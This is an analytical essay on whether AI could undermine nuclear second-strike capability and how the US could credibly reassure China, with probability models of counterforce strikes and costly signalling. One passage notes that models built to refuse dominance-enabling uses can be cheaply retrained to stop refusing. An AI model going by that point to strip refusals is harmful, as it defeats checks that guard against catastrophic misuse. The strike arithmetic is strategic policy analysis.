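To defeat nuclear deterrence, a state would have to take away its rival's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025), described three ways to do this. The attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before they are launched (counterforce), stop the launch order from getting through, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will make any of these reliable.

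In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make it possible to defeat nuclear deterrence. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones that sneak up on enemy missiles and sabotage them, and thousands of interceptors for each missile.

### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons on submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, with considerable distortion. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

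AI might detect a submarine by combining faint signals that mean little separately, such as sounds, the steel hull's disturbance of the earth's magnetic field, and a slight surface wake visible to satellite radar. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead could afford enough satellites for this by the mid-2030s. He also proposes satellite-mounted lasers that could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine after a satellite detects it. The lasers now used to survey the seabed from aircraft reach only tens of metres down, so 200 metres from orbit seems optimistic.

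Better science could matter more for magnetic detection. The magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to work from ten times as far away. If today's sensors reach one kilometre and the submarines could be anywhere in 50 million square kilometres of ocean, covering that area would take about 16 million sensors. With a reach of ten kilometres it would take about 160,000, which a rich country could conceivably build. Pruet and colleagues note that AI is starting to help in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

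Somebody would also have to place these sensors, power them and collect their reports, often in hostile waters. Chinese submarines mostly stay close to home, and covering the South China Sea's roughly 3.5 million square kilometres would take only about 11,000 of the better sensors, but Chinese ships could sweep them up. Winter-Levy also points out that a navy can jam sensors or use a decoy to broadcast a recording of a submarine. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that countries could move their missile submarines into lakes such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai if they could no longer hide them at sea.

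These responses might come too late if research moved fast enough. Pruet and colleagues imagine a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing research. By 2040, the field would then reach a level that it would otherwise reach about fifty years after the Columbia-class submarines retire. The same AI could help submarine designers make quieter boats and better decoys, but a navy cannot easily rebuild a hull or a reactor, while its enemy can add new sensors every year.

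The United States has had a temporary advantage of this kind before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, its navy could track Soviet submarines better than most people realised, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says the tracking was never good enough to support a disarming strike.

### Finding launchers and hitting silos

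The attacker's task is easier on land. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that computers were already undermining the two main ways of protecting a missile: hiding it and hardening its shelter. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about an 80 percent chance by 2017. They wrote before large language models existed, so their argument does not depend on superintelligence.

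According to the Pentagon, China has built more than 300 new silos. If the United States aimed two such warheads at each of 300 silos, about 12 silos would survive. A third warhead per silo would leave two or three, but the attack would then use 900 warheads, around half of those the United States has deployed. China could also launch its missiles before the warheads landed.

Russia and China carry other missiles on trucks, which can hide under nets and bridges or in tunnels. An attacker who loses sight of a truck has to bombard everywhere it could have gone. Suppose the truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a nuclear warhead can disable it from three kilometres away. If analysts need an hour to spot the truck in a satellite image and the attacker's missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive, the truck could be 60 kilometres away, and covering the area would take about 400 warheads. If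 software spots the truck at once, about 45 would be enough. Pimpale says that a submarine's missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which would cut the number to about five.

China's truck-mounted missile launchers are the weapons most exposed to existing AI, because AI is already good at recognising vehicles in images and China parades the launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. However, mobile launchers have been very hard to hit in the past. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile launchers without one confirmed kill.

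Many of the countermeasures are cheap. Trucks that drive twice as fast can hide in four times the area, and five good decoys for each truck multiply the number of targets by six. Lalwani adds that a state can hang nets over roads or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. A state can do all of this without AI as good as the attacker's.

### Missile defence

Any missile that survived would still have to get past the attacker's defences. The attacker would have less than half an hour to track warheads that travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, among decoys that look the same to radar and heat sensors. Winter-Levy says a system able to stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's might cost the United States $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

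Pimpale thinks AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always afford to add more. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence would win. That would be a hundredfold cut, but elsewhere he predicts only a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal.

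Pimpale's evidence does not support even a tenfold cut in costs. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall to 30 to 50 percent of their present level. The rest of the spending goes to production, including welding and raw materials. Pimpale argues that production costs would fall too, because a component such as a satellite's star tracker can sell for over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand.

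Interceptors in orbit, which he favours, have the further problem that they keep moving, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the world. The American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles fired together would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit, or 1,600 per missile. Even at $100,000 per interceptor, that is $160 million per missile stopped. The United States dropped the idea as too expensive after the Cold War but has revived it for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield.

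A rival could also bypass missile defences. Fearon says that American missile defence seems to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean and strike a port. A state could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities in advance. Fearon doubts that governments could be sure of stopping this, since they have failed to stop drug smuggling despite great efforts.

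### Disrupting command

A cyberattack on nuclear command would try to blind the enemy's early-warning systems or block the order to retaliate. It needs no new satellites or interceptors, so a better AI model could improve this kind of attack sooner than other ways of defeating deterrence.

The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, and can send the same message in many ways. Some countries' bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy stresses that an attacker cannot test its software on the real networks without seeming to start a war. It would have to rely on a model of the enemy's system built from incomplete intelligence. Blocking an order only delays retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the victim restored contact with them.

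Fearon's main countermeasure is to disconnect these systems from other networks and use printed codes. This helps but does not protect them completely, since Stuxnet reached an Iranian plant that had no internet connection. Mythos also reportedly found flaws in classified American systems within hours, which is worrying, though it presumably had better access to them than Beijing would.

Some states have arranged to retaliate even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were killed. China has revealed much less about its arrangements. If the Communist Party distrusts its generals too much to let them launch without orders, its missiles may depend more on a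 few people and communication links in Beijing. Letting commanders launch without orders would fix this weakness, but it would allow one mistaken officer to start a nuclear war.

### How perfect a strike has to be

A simple model shows how these methods would work together. Suppose a country has N warheads. The attacker destroys each one before launch with probability p and intercepts each survivor with probability q. The expected number that arrive is

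N × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

An attacker that had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, and a 50 percent chance of intercepting each survivor, should still expect one warhead to arrive. The chance that none arrives would be only about 37 percent. These probabilities are illustrative, and far better than any military has shown it can achieve. To have a 95 percent chance that none arrives, the attacker would have to reduce each warhead's chance of getting through from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,900.

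The table applies the same probabilities to arsenals of different sizes. The Chinese stockpile figures are Pentagon estimates, and the American figure is a Federation of American Scientists estimate.

| Warheads | Roughly matches | Expected arrivals | Chance that none arrives | Leak rate needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinese missiles able to reach the US mainland in the 1990s | 0.1 | 90 percent | 1 in 390 |
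| 200 | China's stockpile in 2020 | 1 | 37 percent | 1 in 3,900 |
| 600 | China's stockpile in 2024 | 3 | 5 percent | 1 in 11,700 |
| 1,000 | China's expected stockpile in 2030 | 5 | 0.7 percent | 1 in 19,500 |
| 1,770 | Deployed US warheads in early 2025 | 9 | 0.01 percent | 1 in 34,500 |

Only some of China's warheads are on missiles that can reach the American mainland, so the rows for its stockpile overstate the danger to the United States. The exact figures matter less than the pattern, which is that AI threatens small arsenals most. By expanding its arsenal from 200 warheads to 600, China cuts the attacker's chance of escaping unharmed from 37 percent to 5 percent without improving its own AI.

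The model also wrongly assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. A submarine's warheads all sink with it, and a single flaw in a command network could stop every missile. Suppose that 200 warheads depend on one link, and the attacker has a 99.5 percent chance of cutting it. On average, one warhead still arrives, but now either none arrives or all 200 do. An attacker would therefore gain most from finding a weakness that the weapons share.

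The attacker would also be relying entirely on that weakness. Suppose that the attack on the link has an 80 percent chance of working, and that a failure warns the victim early enough to launch half its missiles. If the attacker's defences stop half of those, it has an 80 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 20 percent chance of being hit by about 50 warheads.

Leaders would have no good way to tell which of these cases they faced. Fearon cannot see how even a very capable AI could estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's weapons were.

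An imperfect strike could still have some coercive value. A president who expected three warheads to arrive instead of 300 might take greater risks over Taiwan. But three nuclear explosions in American cities would be the worst disaster in the country's history, and very few of the demands Washington might make of Beijing would justify that loss.

### Whether a lead would last long enough

Most specialists who have examined the question doubt that AI will make a disarming strike possible. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can accept. They cite a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, who concludes that the technical conditions make this unlikely even if only one country has powerful AI. Readers cannot check that analysis until it is published, but Fearon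 and Winter-Levy reach similar conclusions by separate arguments.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may even favour the side that hides its weapons. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could serve as a "fog of war machine" by making deception more effective. He also argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be too hard for any computer, because the necessary information is missing.

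Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), researchers connected with Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, are more worried, mainly about American forces. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* argues that defence planners rely on science advancing at roughly the pace at which states replace their weapons. AI could make science advance much faster than that. Between 1994 and 2016, scientists' accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate they would have needed until the 2070s to match what the AI program AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade, so a similarly sudden advance in weapons research could come long before anyone had adapted.

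Protein structure was an unusually suitable problem for AI, however, because AlphaFold could learn from a large public collection of correct answers. Navies keep the positions of their missile submarines secret and can use decoys to mislead anyone searching for them. Generous and colleagues know of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they add that a rival would keep one secret. They recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed, and they accept that this could start a destabilising arms race.

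The present American lead of six to nine months is much too short for most of these methods. Satellites, undersea sensors and interceptors take years to build, and China would see many of them being put in place. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a lead that lasts for years, or AI that speeds up manufacturing as much as design. Lalwani accepts that extremely fast progress could change her conclusion. The exception is an attack on nuclear command, which a state could prepare secretly within months, but it would also be the method the state could be least confident would work.

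### Fear of losing retaliation

A government can act on a perceived threat to its nuclear forces even if it is mistaken about the threat. Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, including how confident states are in them. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold, but according to Rodriguez, who interviewed them, they warn that AI could still cause arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times.

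The simplest response is to build more weapons, because a larger arsenal is harder to defeat. China's recent expansion probably owes little to AI, but Chinese experts have long worried that American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons could together neutralise a small arsenal. AI would strengthen that worry. If China built more weapons in response, the United States would face a larger Chinese arsenal alongside Russia's and feel pressure to add warheads of its own, even if all three governments wanted only to be able to retaliate.

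A state can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects silo-based missiles from even the most accurate strike, but it makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. An officer facing missiles that arrive in ten minutes would have much less time than Petrov had. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a person under time pressure can still believe a false alarm.

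The most extreme response is preventive war. In the model that Patell and Guest use, a state attacks if the chance that its rival will dominate it, multiplied by the harm that domination would do, exceeds the harm it would suffer by fighting now. If Beijing put the harm of domination at 100 and the harm of war at 80, it would attack only if it thought domination more than 80 percent likely. A war with the United States could turn nuclear, so the harm would be very high and a deliberate attack seems unlikely. Sabotaging American AI projects would do China much less harm, so a lower perceived chance of domination could lead Beijing to try it. MAIM relies on this lower threshold for sabotage.

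Fearon worries more about a crisis in which each side suspects the other is about to strike. A leader who doubts his missiles would survive has a reason to use them early, which gives a rival who knows this a reason to go first. The safer remedies, such as more submarines and better decoys, take years to deploy. But a government that already has early-warning satellites and missiles ready to fire can adopt launch on warning with a single order, so if the fear arises suddenly, it is likely to choose this more dangerous response first.

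## Why a promise of defensive use is hard to believe

Fear of a disarming strike can lead to war, so a country that leads in AI and wants peace has good reason to reassure the other side. China already promises to use military AI only for defence, and an American president could say the same, but a government planning an attack would make that promise too.

### The security dilemma

A state that arms for its own safety usually makes its neighbours less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. The neighbours then arm as well, and the first state may end up worse off than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis wrote the standard account of it in 1978.

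Jervis thought leaders make the dilemma worse by assuming that others can see their good intentions. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning a Soviet protest proved Soviet guilt, but a Soviet government that honestly feared attack would have protested too. It is also risky to assume that a rival has only limited grievances, as British leaders did with Hitler in the 1930s.

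The severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If one dollar of defence offsets three dollars of attack, two countries with equal budgets can both be safe. If offsetting one dollar of attack takes three dollars of defence, neither can be safe, and each may be tempted to strike first.

It also matters whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A line of forts cannot cross a border, but most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, yet Egypt used them in 1973 to cover its army's attack on Israeli forces. When defence is stronger than attack and looks different from it, two states that only want safety can both have it. When attack is stronger and the two look alike, even a peaceful state has to behave like an aggressor. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 had come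 close to this.

Whether AI favours attack or defence varies from one use to another, but in almost every use it is hard to tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. The NSA can use Mythos to find and repair flaws in American networks, or to find flaws in Chinese networks and break in. A shipyard needs months or years to turn a minesweeper into a landing ship, but an operator can switch a model from defence to attack with a new instruction.

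Outsiders also cannot see what a model can do. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan and the United States argued over whether Japan could have 60 or 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the Americans, and each could count the other's cruisers. Satellite images show a data centre's size, but not whether the models inside it can disable a command network, which even their developers learn only by testing them.

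Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* uses Jervis's two variables to reach a much more hopeful conclusion. He expects AI-designed defences and inspections to move the great powers from Jervis's most dangerous situation to his safest. Inspections might work for a short-range interceptor that inspectors can take apart, but they would not settle the powers' doubts about the AI that designed it, which could design an offensive weapon a week later.

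### How much a signal reveals

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Washington wants AI only for defence. Washington then promises never to attack with it. A defensive government would always make this promise, and an aggressive one would make it 90 percent of the time, since it would lose nothing by promising and might make Beijing relax. Out of 100 possible governments, all 60 defensive ones and 36 of the 40 aggressive ones would promise. Beijing's confidence that Washington is defensive therefore rises from 60 percent to 60 out of 96, or 62.5 percent.

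Now suppose that Washington lets Chinese inspectors into its data centres, and that an aggressive government would do this only 20 percent of the time. Then all 60 defensive governments and 8 of the 40 aggressive ones would agree, and Beijing's confidence that Washington is defensive would rise to about 88 percent. The less willing an aggressive government would be to accept inspections, the more Washington's acceptance should reassure Beijing. Repeating the promise adds little, because a government willing to make it falsely would usually be willing to repeat it.

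Some defensive governments would probably refuse to open their data centres, because they have secrets to protect too. If only half would agree, agreeing raises Beijing's confidence that the government is defensive to 79 percent, and refusing lowers it to 48 percent.

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, and a costly signal is an action that an aggressor would find too expensive to imitate. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie his hands by making a commitment that his own public will punish him for breaking, or sink costs by doing something that is expensive at once, such as mobilising troops. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applies costly signals to reassurance. A good example is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut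 its forces by 500,000 troops. He also promised to withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire, which an army planning to invade West Germany would have needed.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, uses a model of crisis bargaining to show that talk alone can change what states believe about each other's intentions. A state that feels threatened can build arms, find new allies or strike first, so a hostile statement is risky and a government will not make one lightly. This reasoning gives less support to promises of peace, because an aggressor also wants its rival to lower its guard.

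Whether 62.5 or 88 percent is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing to superintelligence and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. But a state that believes in decisive advantage would probably rate being left behind as much worse than a race. If it rated that outcome at minus 20, it would need to be about 72 percent sure that its rival would hold back. The costly act in the earlier example, at 88 percent, would then be enough, but the promise, at 62.5 percent, would not.

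### A promise from a rising power

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that two states can go to war even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. This can happen if power is about to shift quickly and the rising state has no way to commit to restraint once it is stronger.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. The stronger state has a 60 percent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 48 to it. Its rival's chance of winning is about to rise from 40 to 80 percent. After that, the rival could expect 64 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving the declining state at most 36. The declining state does better by fighting now. Both states would prefer a permanent equal split, and the rising state would willingly sign a treaty to that effect, but it would gain by breaking it later.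 With these war losses, the declining state fights whenever the shift is larger than 25 percentage points, provided both sides care mainly about the long run.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. Once the United States is clearly going to win, Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but by then China could do very little to enforce the promise.

In Powell's model, no shift in power is large enough to make war worthwhile if the war would destroy at least half of what the two sides are fighting over. This is somewhat reassuring, because a nuclear war between the United States and China would probably destroy far more than half. But a leader who believed he could keep the fighting limited would assume a much smaller loss. Katzke and Futerman worry that a rival might make this assumption and expect to get away with a cyberattack or a conventional strike on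 American data centres.

### When the prize is dominance

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it an easy way to do so. They call this policy restraint and argue that it serves American interests, because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States even if it won. They add that Washington sometimes gave up nuclear war-fighting ability during the Cold War to make the balance with Moscow more stable.

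They identify two problems that ordinary signals do not solve. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that costs that look large today may look small compared with future gains. A penalty of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of America's yearly output. If AI made the economy ten times as large, the same penalty would be about 0.3 percent. Past behaviour also becomes a poor guide, because a country may act differently once other states can no longer resist it and it no longer has to bargain with them.

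The second is the type shift problem. Governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them, perhaps most of all when dominance is within reach. Suppose Beijing is 88 percent sure that the present American government is defensive, but sees a 20 percent chance that a defensive government will turn aggressive before it gains a decisive advantage. Beijing can then be only about 71 percent confident that the government will still be defensive when it gains that advantage. Beijing has already seen American policy reverse, as when the United States agreed to the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 and left it under a new president in 2018.

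Patell and Guest then go through four kinds of costly signal. Two are Fearon's. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added the others.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Possible AI example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Money for research on making models obey rules | An aggressor will pay it too |
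| Installment | Later, whatever it does | The yearly cost of continuing that research | An aggressor will pay it too |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the money if it keeps its word | AI chips held in another country | The chips may be worth less than dominance |

Sunk costs fail as a signal of restraint because an aggressive government would spend whatever a restrained one would. Suppose China will attack unless it sees a signal, and that the United States would lose 80 in the war. Dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 80 on the signal to avoid the war. The aggressive one would spend up to 180, because it avoids the war and also gets to dominate. In the earlier example, aggressors would therefore imitate the signal every time instead of 20 percent of the time, and Beijing's confidence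 would stay at 60 percent.

Tied hands can work in a different way. If the penalty for breaking the promise were greater than the 100 that dominance is worth, even an aggressive government would make the promise and keep it. Beijing could then rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government it faced. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, particularly if the country gains from it, and foreign governments have little leverage over a state that no longer needs them.

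Signals that use reducible costs rely on material costs instead of reputation. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made signals more credible even when the costs were low, while the other three kinds worked when costs were high. One of his examples is a government that builds bomb shelters, which cost money now and save lives if war comes. But building shelters shows a willingness to fight, and nobody has much experience of using reducible costs to show restraint.

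### Removing the option of attack

A state could also try to make an attack impossible, through what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. It would build its AI systems without the abilities that could give it dominance, or with those abilities but designed to refuse to use them, even when the government asks. A rival who was certain of this would be completely reassured.

Such certainty is a long way off. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. China would have to confirm both that the models it knew about were harmless and that there were no secret ones, which could mean tracking most of the large data centres in the United States. A harmless model could still help invent a sensor or a material that engineers later used in a weapon. It could also help build a successor without the restriction, so the guarantee would have to carry over to each new generation of models.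 A rule that permanent is also dangerous, because nobody could correct it if it turned out to be bad.

The most immediate practical step is for developers to write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would take little effort, and the public could see any later change to a published specification. But it would prove very little about the versions that the armed forces use, because anyone who holds a copy of a model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. The US government's break with Anthropic in early 2026 also suggests that the Pentagon does not want a developer's rules to limit what it can do.

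Hardware limits would be harder to remove. Researchers have proposed mechanisms on AI chips that would block certain uses and let outsiders verify that those uses are blocked, but developing them may take several years. Even with these mechanisms, a chip that allows physics or chemistry research will sometimes help weapons research.

Most of the institutional proposals aim to make a secret or hasty attack harder. Washington could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, or set public rules for who may use models whose restrictions have been removed. It could also end an exception that lets the defence secretary tell only a few members of Congress about some of the most secret weapons programmes. The last idea could backfire, because Beijing would see a special rule for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were coming.

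Giving Congress more control over the use of force looks like the strongest of these measures, because a law is public and outlasts the president who signs it. But presidents have found ways around the existing law. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the law's 60-day limit did not apply. Patell and Guest point out that a reform bill introduced in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It would not have covered an AI-run cyberattack that disabled China's nuclear command in an afternoon.

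All of these measures bind the government, while private companies build the models. This distinction may matter less to Beijing than to Washington. Chinese military researchers who studied Google DeepMind's Go-playing program treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest also sketch three more radical mechanisms, which they think Washington is very unlikely to accept today:

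- In an escrow arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked. It would have to be a country that Beijing trusted and Washington could not intimidate, and few countries fit that description.
- An active shield is a weapon that cannot fire unless an enemy has attacked. The weapon would have to judge who started a war, and both sides would try to fool it. A simpler version would shut down when it entered Chinese airspace, but a missile with that limit could not retaliate against China, so the idea suits interceptors better than nuclear forces.
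- Under automatic degradation, a first strike by the United States would cut off the power to its own military data centres. China would then have a motive to fake the evidence of a strike.

The Iran deal contained a milder penalty of the third kind. Any party could start a process that would restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025 and the sanctions returned, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even an automatic penalty depends on governments agreeing that it was triggered properly.

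### How sure a rival has to be

So far the argument has mostly assumed that Beijing expects the United States to become dominant and wants to know what happens next. Patell and Guest think real leaders would be much less certain. They might doubt that AI can make any state dominant, that the United States would be the one to achieve it, or that it would use such power to destroy other governments. They give no figures, but invented ones show why these doubts matter. Suppose Beijing puts the first at 30 percent. If dominance is possible, it sees a 50 percent chance that the United States will achieve it, and then a 40 percent chance that Washington will use it that way. The chance of destruction is

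0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

or 6 percent. If inspections and a few new laws cut the last figure from 40 to 20 percent, the total falls to 3 percent. Neither law nor inspection has to prove that the United States is harmless. Each only has to help keep the danger below the level at which war looks better than waiting. The reassurance may not need to last long either. If China expects to catch up within a year, a promise that holds for two years is nearly as good as a permanent one.

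Multiplying the three figures like this can understate the risk, because they probably rise and fall together. Suppose Beijing thinks AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. If it is slow, the three probabilities are 10, 30 and 20 percent. If it is fast, they are 50, 70 and 60 percent, because a sudden lead is easier to win and more tempting to use. The averages are still 30, 50 and 40 percent, but the overall chance of destruction is now about 11 percent. If Beijing becomes convinced that progress is fast, that chance rises to 21 percent.

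Even a 6 percent chance of domination might also be too high for a country to accept, because it would lose its independence. By the test for preventive war that Patell and Guest use, that risk justifies an attack only if domination would be about 17 times as bad as the war. If the attack had only an even chance of stopping the American project, domination would have to be about 33 times as bad. Few people would consider domination that much worse than a nuclear war, though leaders who care more about staying in power than about their citizens' lives could more easily do so.

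The threshold for sabotage is much lower than for war. If domination would do China 100 units of harm and a covert cyberattack would do it 2, even a 3 percent chance of domination is enough to justify the cyberattack. Modest reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent a war but not sabotage.

The danger also grows if AI keeps improving and the American lead lasts. Once Beijing is convinced that dominance is possible and that the United States is about to achieve it, its only remaining doubt is about American intentions. In this example, the chance of destruction is then 40 percent. Reassurance would matter most at that point, but hardware limits, inspections and a record of keeping promises all take years to build, so Washington would have to start while the danger still looked small.

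## What the two governments have said and done

Reassurance takes years, but Washington and Beijing have already made promises of restraint for decades, and each has watched what the other did next. For any such promise, it helps to ask exactly what the government said, what it would lose by breaking its word, whether outsiders could tell if it did, and how it then behaved.

### China's record

China's most specific promise is that it will never use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. It made this pledge on the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, and repeated it in its arms control white paper of November 2025. Such a pledge is easy to make, and nobody can inspect the intention behind it. But for decades China's nuclear forces were consistent with the pledge. China had few warheads and kept most of them apart from their missiles, an arrangement poorly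 suited to a first strike.

The recent tripling of China's nuclear stockpile has weakened that evidence. China would have good reason to add warheads whether it only wanted to retaliate or had quietly dropped its no-first-use pledge. The Pentagon also thinks China is moving towards launch on warning. That arguably keeps the pledge, but if China launched after a false alarm, it would be using nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

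China does not publish figures for its nuclear arsenal. Publishing or discussing them would clear up some of the uncertainty, but in July 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks with Washington in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing argues that the United States has far more warheads and has never promised not to use them first. Also in July 2024, China proposed a no-first-use treaty among the five recognised nuclear powers, but Washington did not take up the offer.

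China also calls its whole defence policy defensive. Under its doctrine of active defence, it will not attack unless attacked but will certainly counterattack. How much this restrains China depends on what it counts as an attack. It officially calls its 1979 invasion of Vietnam a counterattack in self-defence. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook by PLA scholars, argues that a violation of sovereignty can justify firing the first shot. By that reasoning, a declaration of independence in Taipei could count as an attack, so the doctrine rules out little that worries Washington.

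The South China Sea provides a clearer test, because Xi made a specific statement about it that anyone with satellite images could check. In September 2015, standing beside President Obama at the White House, he said China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, where it was building artificial islands in waters that several neighbours claim. By 2018 American officials reported anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on three of the artificial islands. Beijing answered that the weapons were defensive and so did not amount to militarisation. Washington imposed only a mild penalty, withdrawing China's invitation to a naval exercise. Chinese coastguard ships have since used water cannon against Philippine boats, and in June 2024 a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash.

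China has never promised not to use force against Taiwan, and a 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" in some circumstances. Its large exercises around the island since 2022 therefore don't break a promise, but they do let its forces practise a blockade. Beijing presents them as warnings to separatists and foreigners. In December 2025 it held two days of live-fire drills, less than two weeks after Washington announced its $10 billion arms package for Taiwan.

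China's 2021 position paper on military AI asks countries, especially major ones, not to seek "absolute military advantage" and to keep weapons under human control. This is closer to general advice than to a promise about the PLA. The PLA's requests for deepfake tools and "intelligent attack" show that it wants offensive capabilities, but a weaker military can want those without seeking an absolute advantage. The paper's wording is so loose that it is hard to say what would violate it.

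Many in Washington think the Chinese government decides for itself what its past promises meant. Chinese officials point out that their country has not fought a major war since 1979, while the United States has fought several. This record is evidence of restraint, though for much of that period China could not have fought far from home.

### The American record

Washington made a statement comparable to Xi's on the Spratlys in a joint communiqué of August 1982, when it said that it did not seek a long-term policy of arms sales to Taiwan and intended to reduce them gradually. The sales have continued for more than 40 years. American officials say the promise depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement, a condition President Reagan set out in a secret memorandum. Beijing regards the sales as a broken promise, much as Washington regards the missiles on the Spratlys. Both promises were easy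 to abandon because they described only an intention.

The United States has made more detailed promises about military AI than China has, but they are no harder to change. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, including that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2023 the State Department launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Neither is a treaty or a law. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 aims for dominance, and its section on responsible AI is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A new defence secretary could quickly reverse that strategy too.

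The Pentagon publishes far more than the PLA, so Beijing can at least read that strategy, but it cannot see everything. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel co-led by Elon Musk, to recommend ways to keep America's military advantage. A federal judge has called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026).

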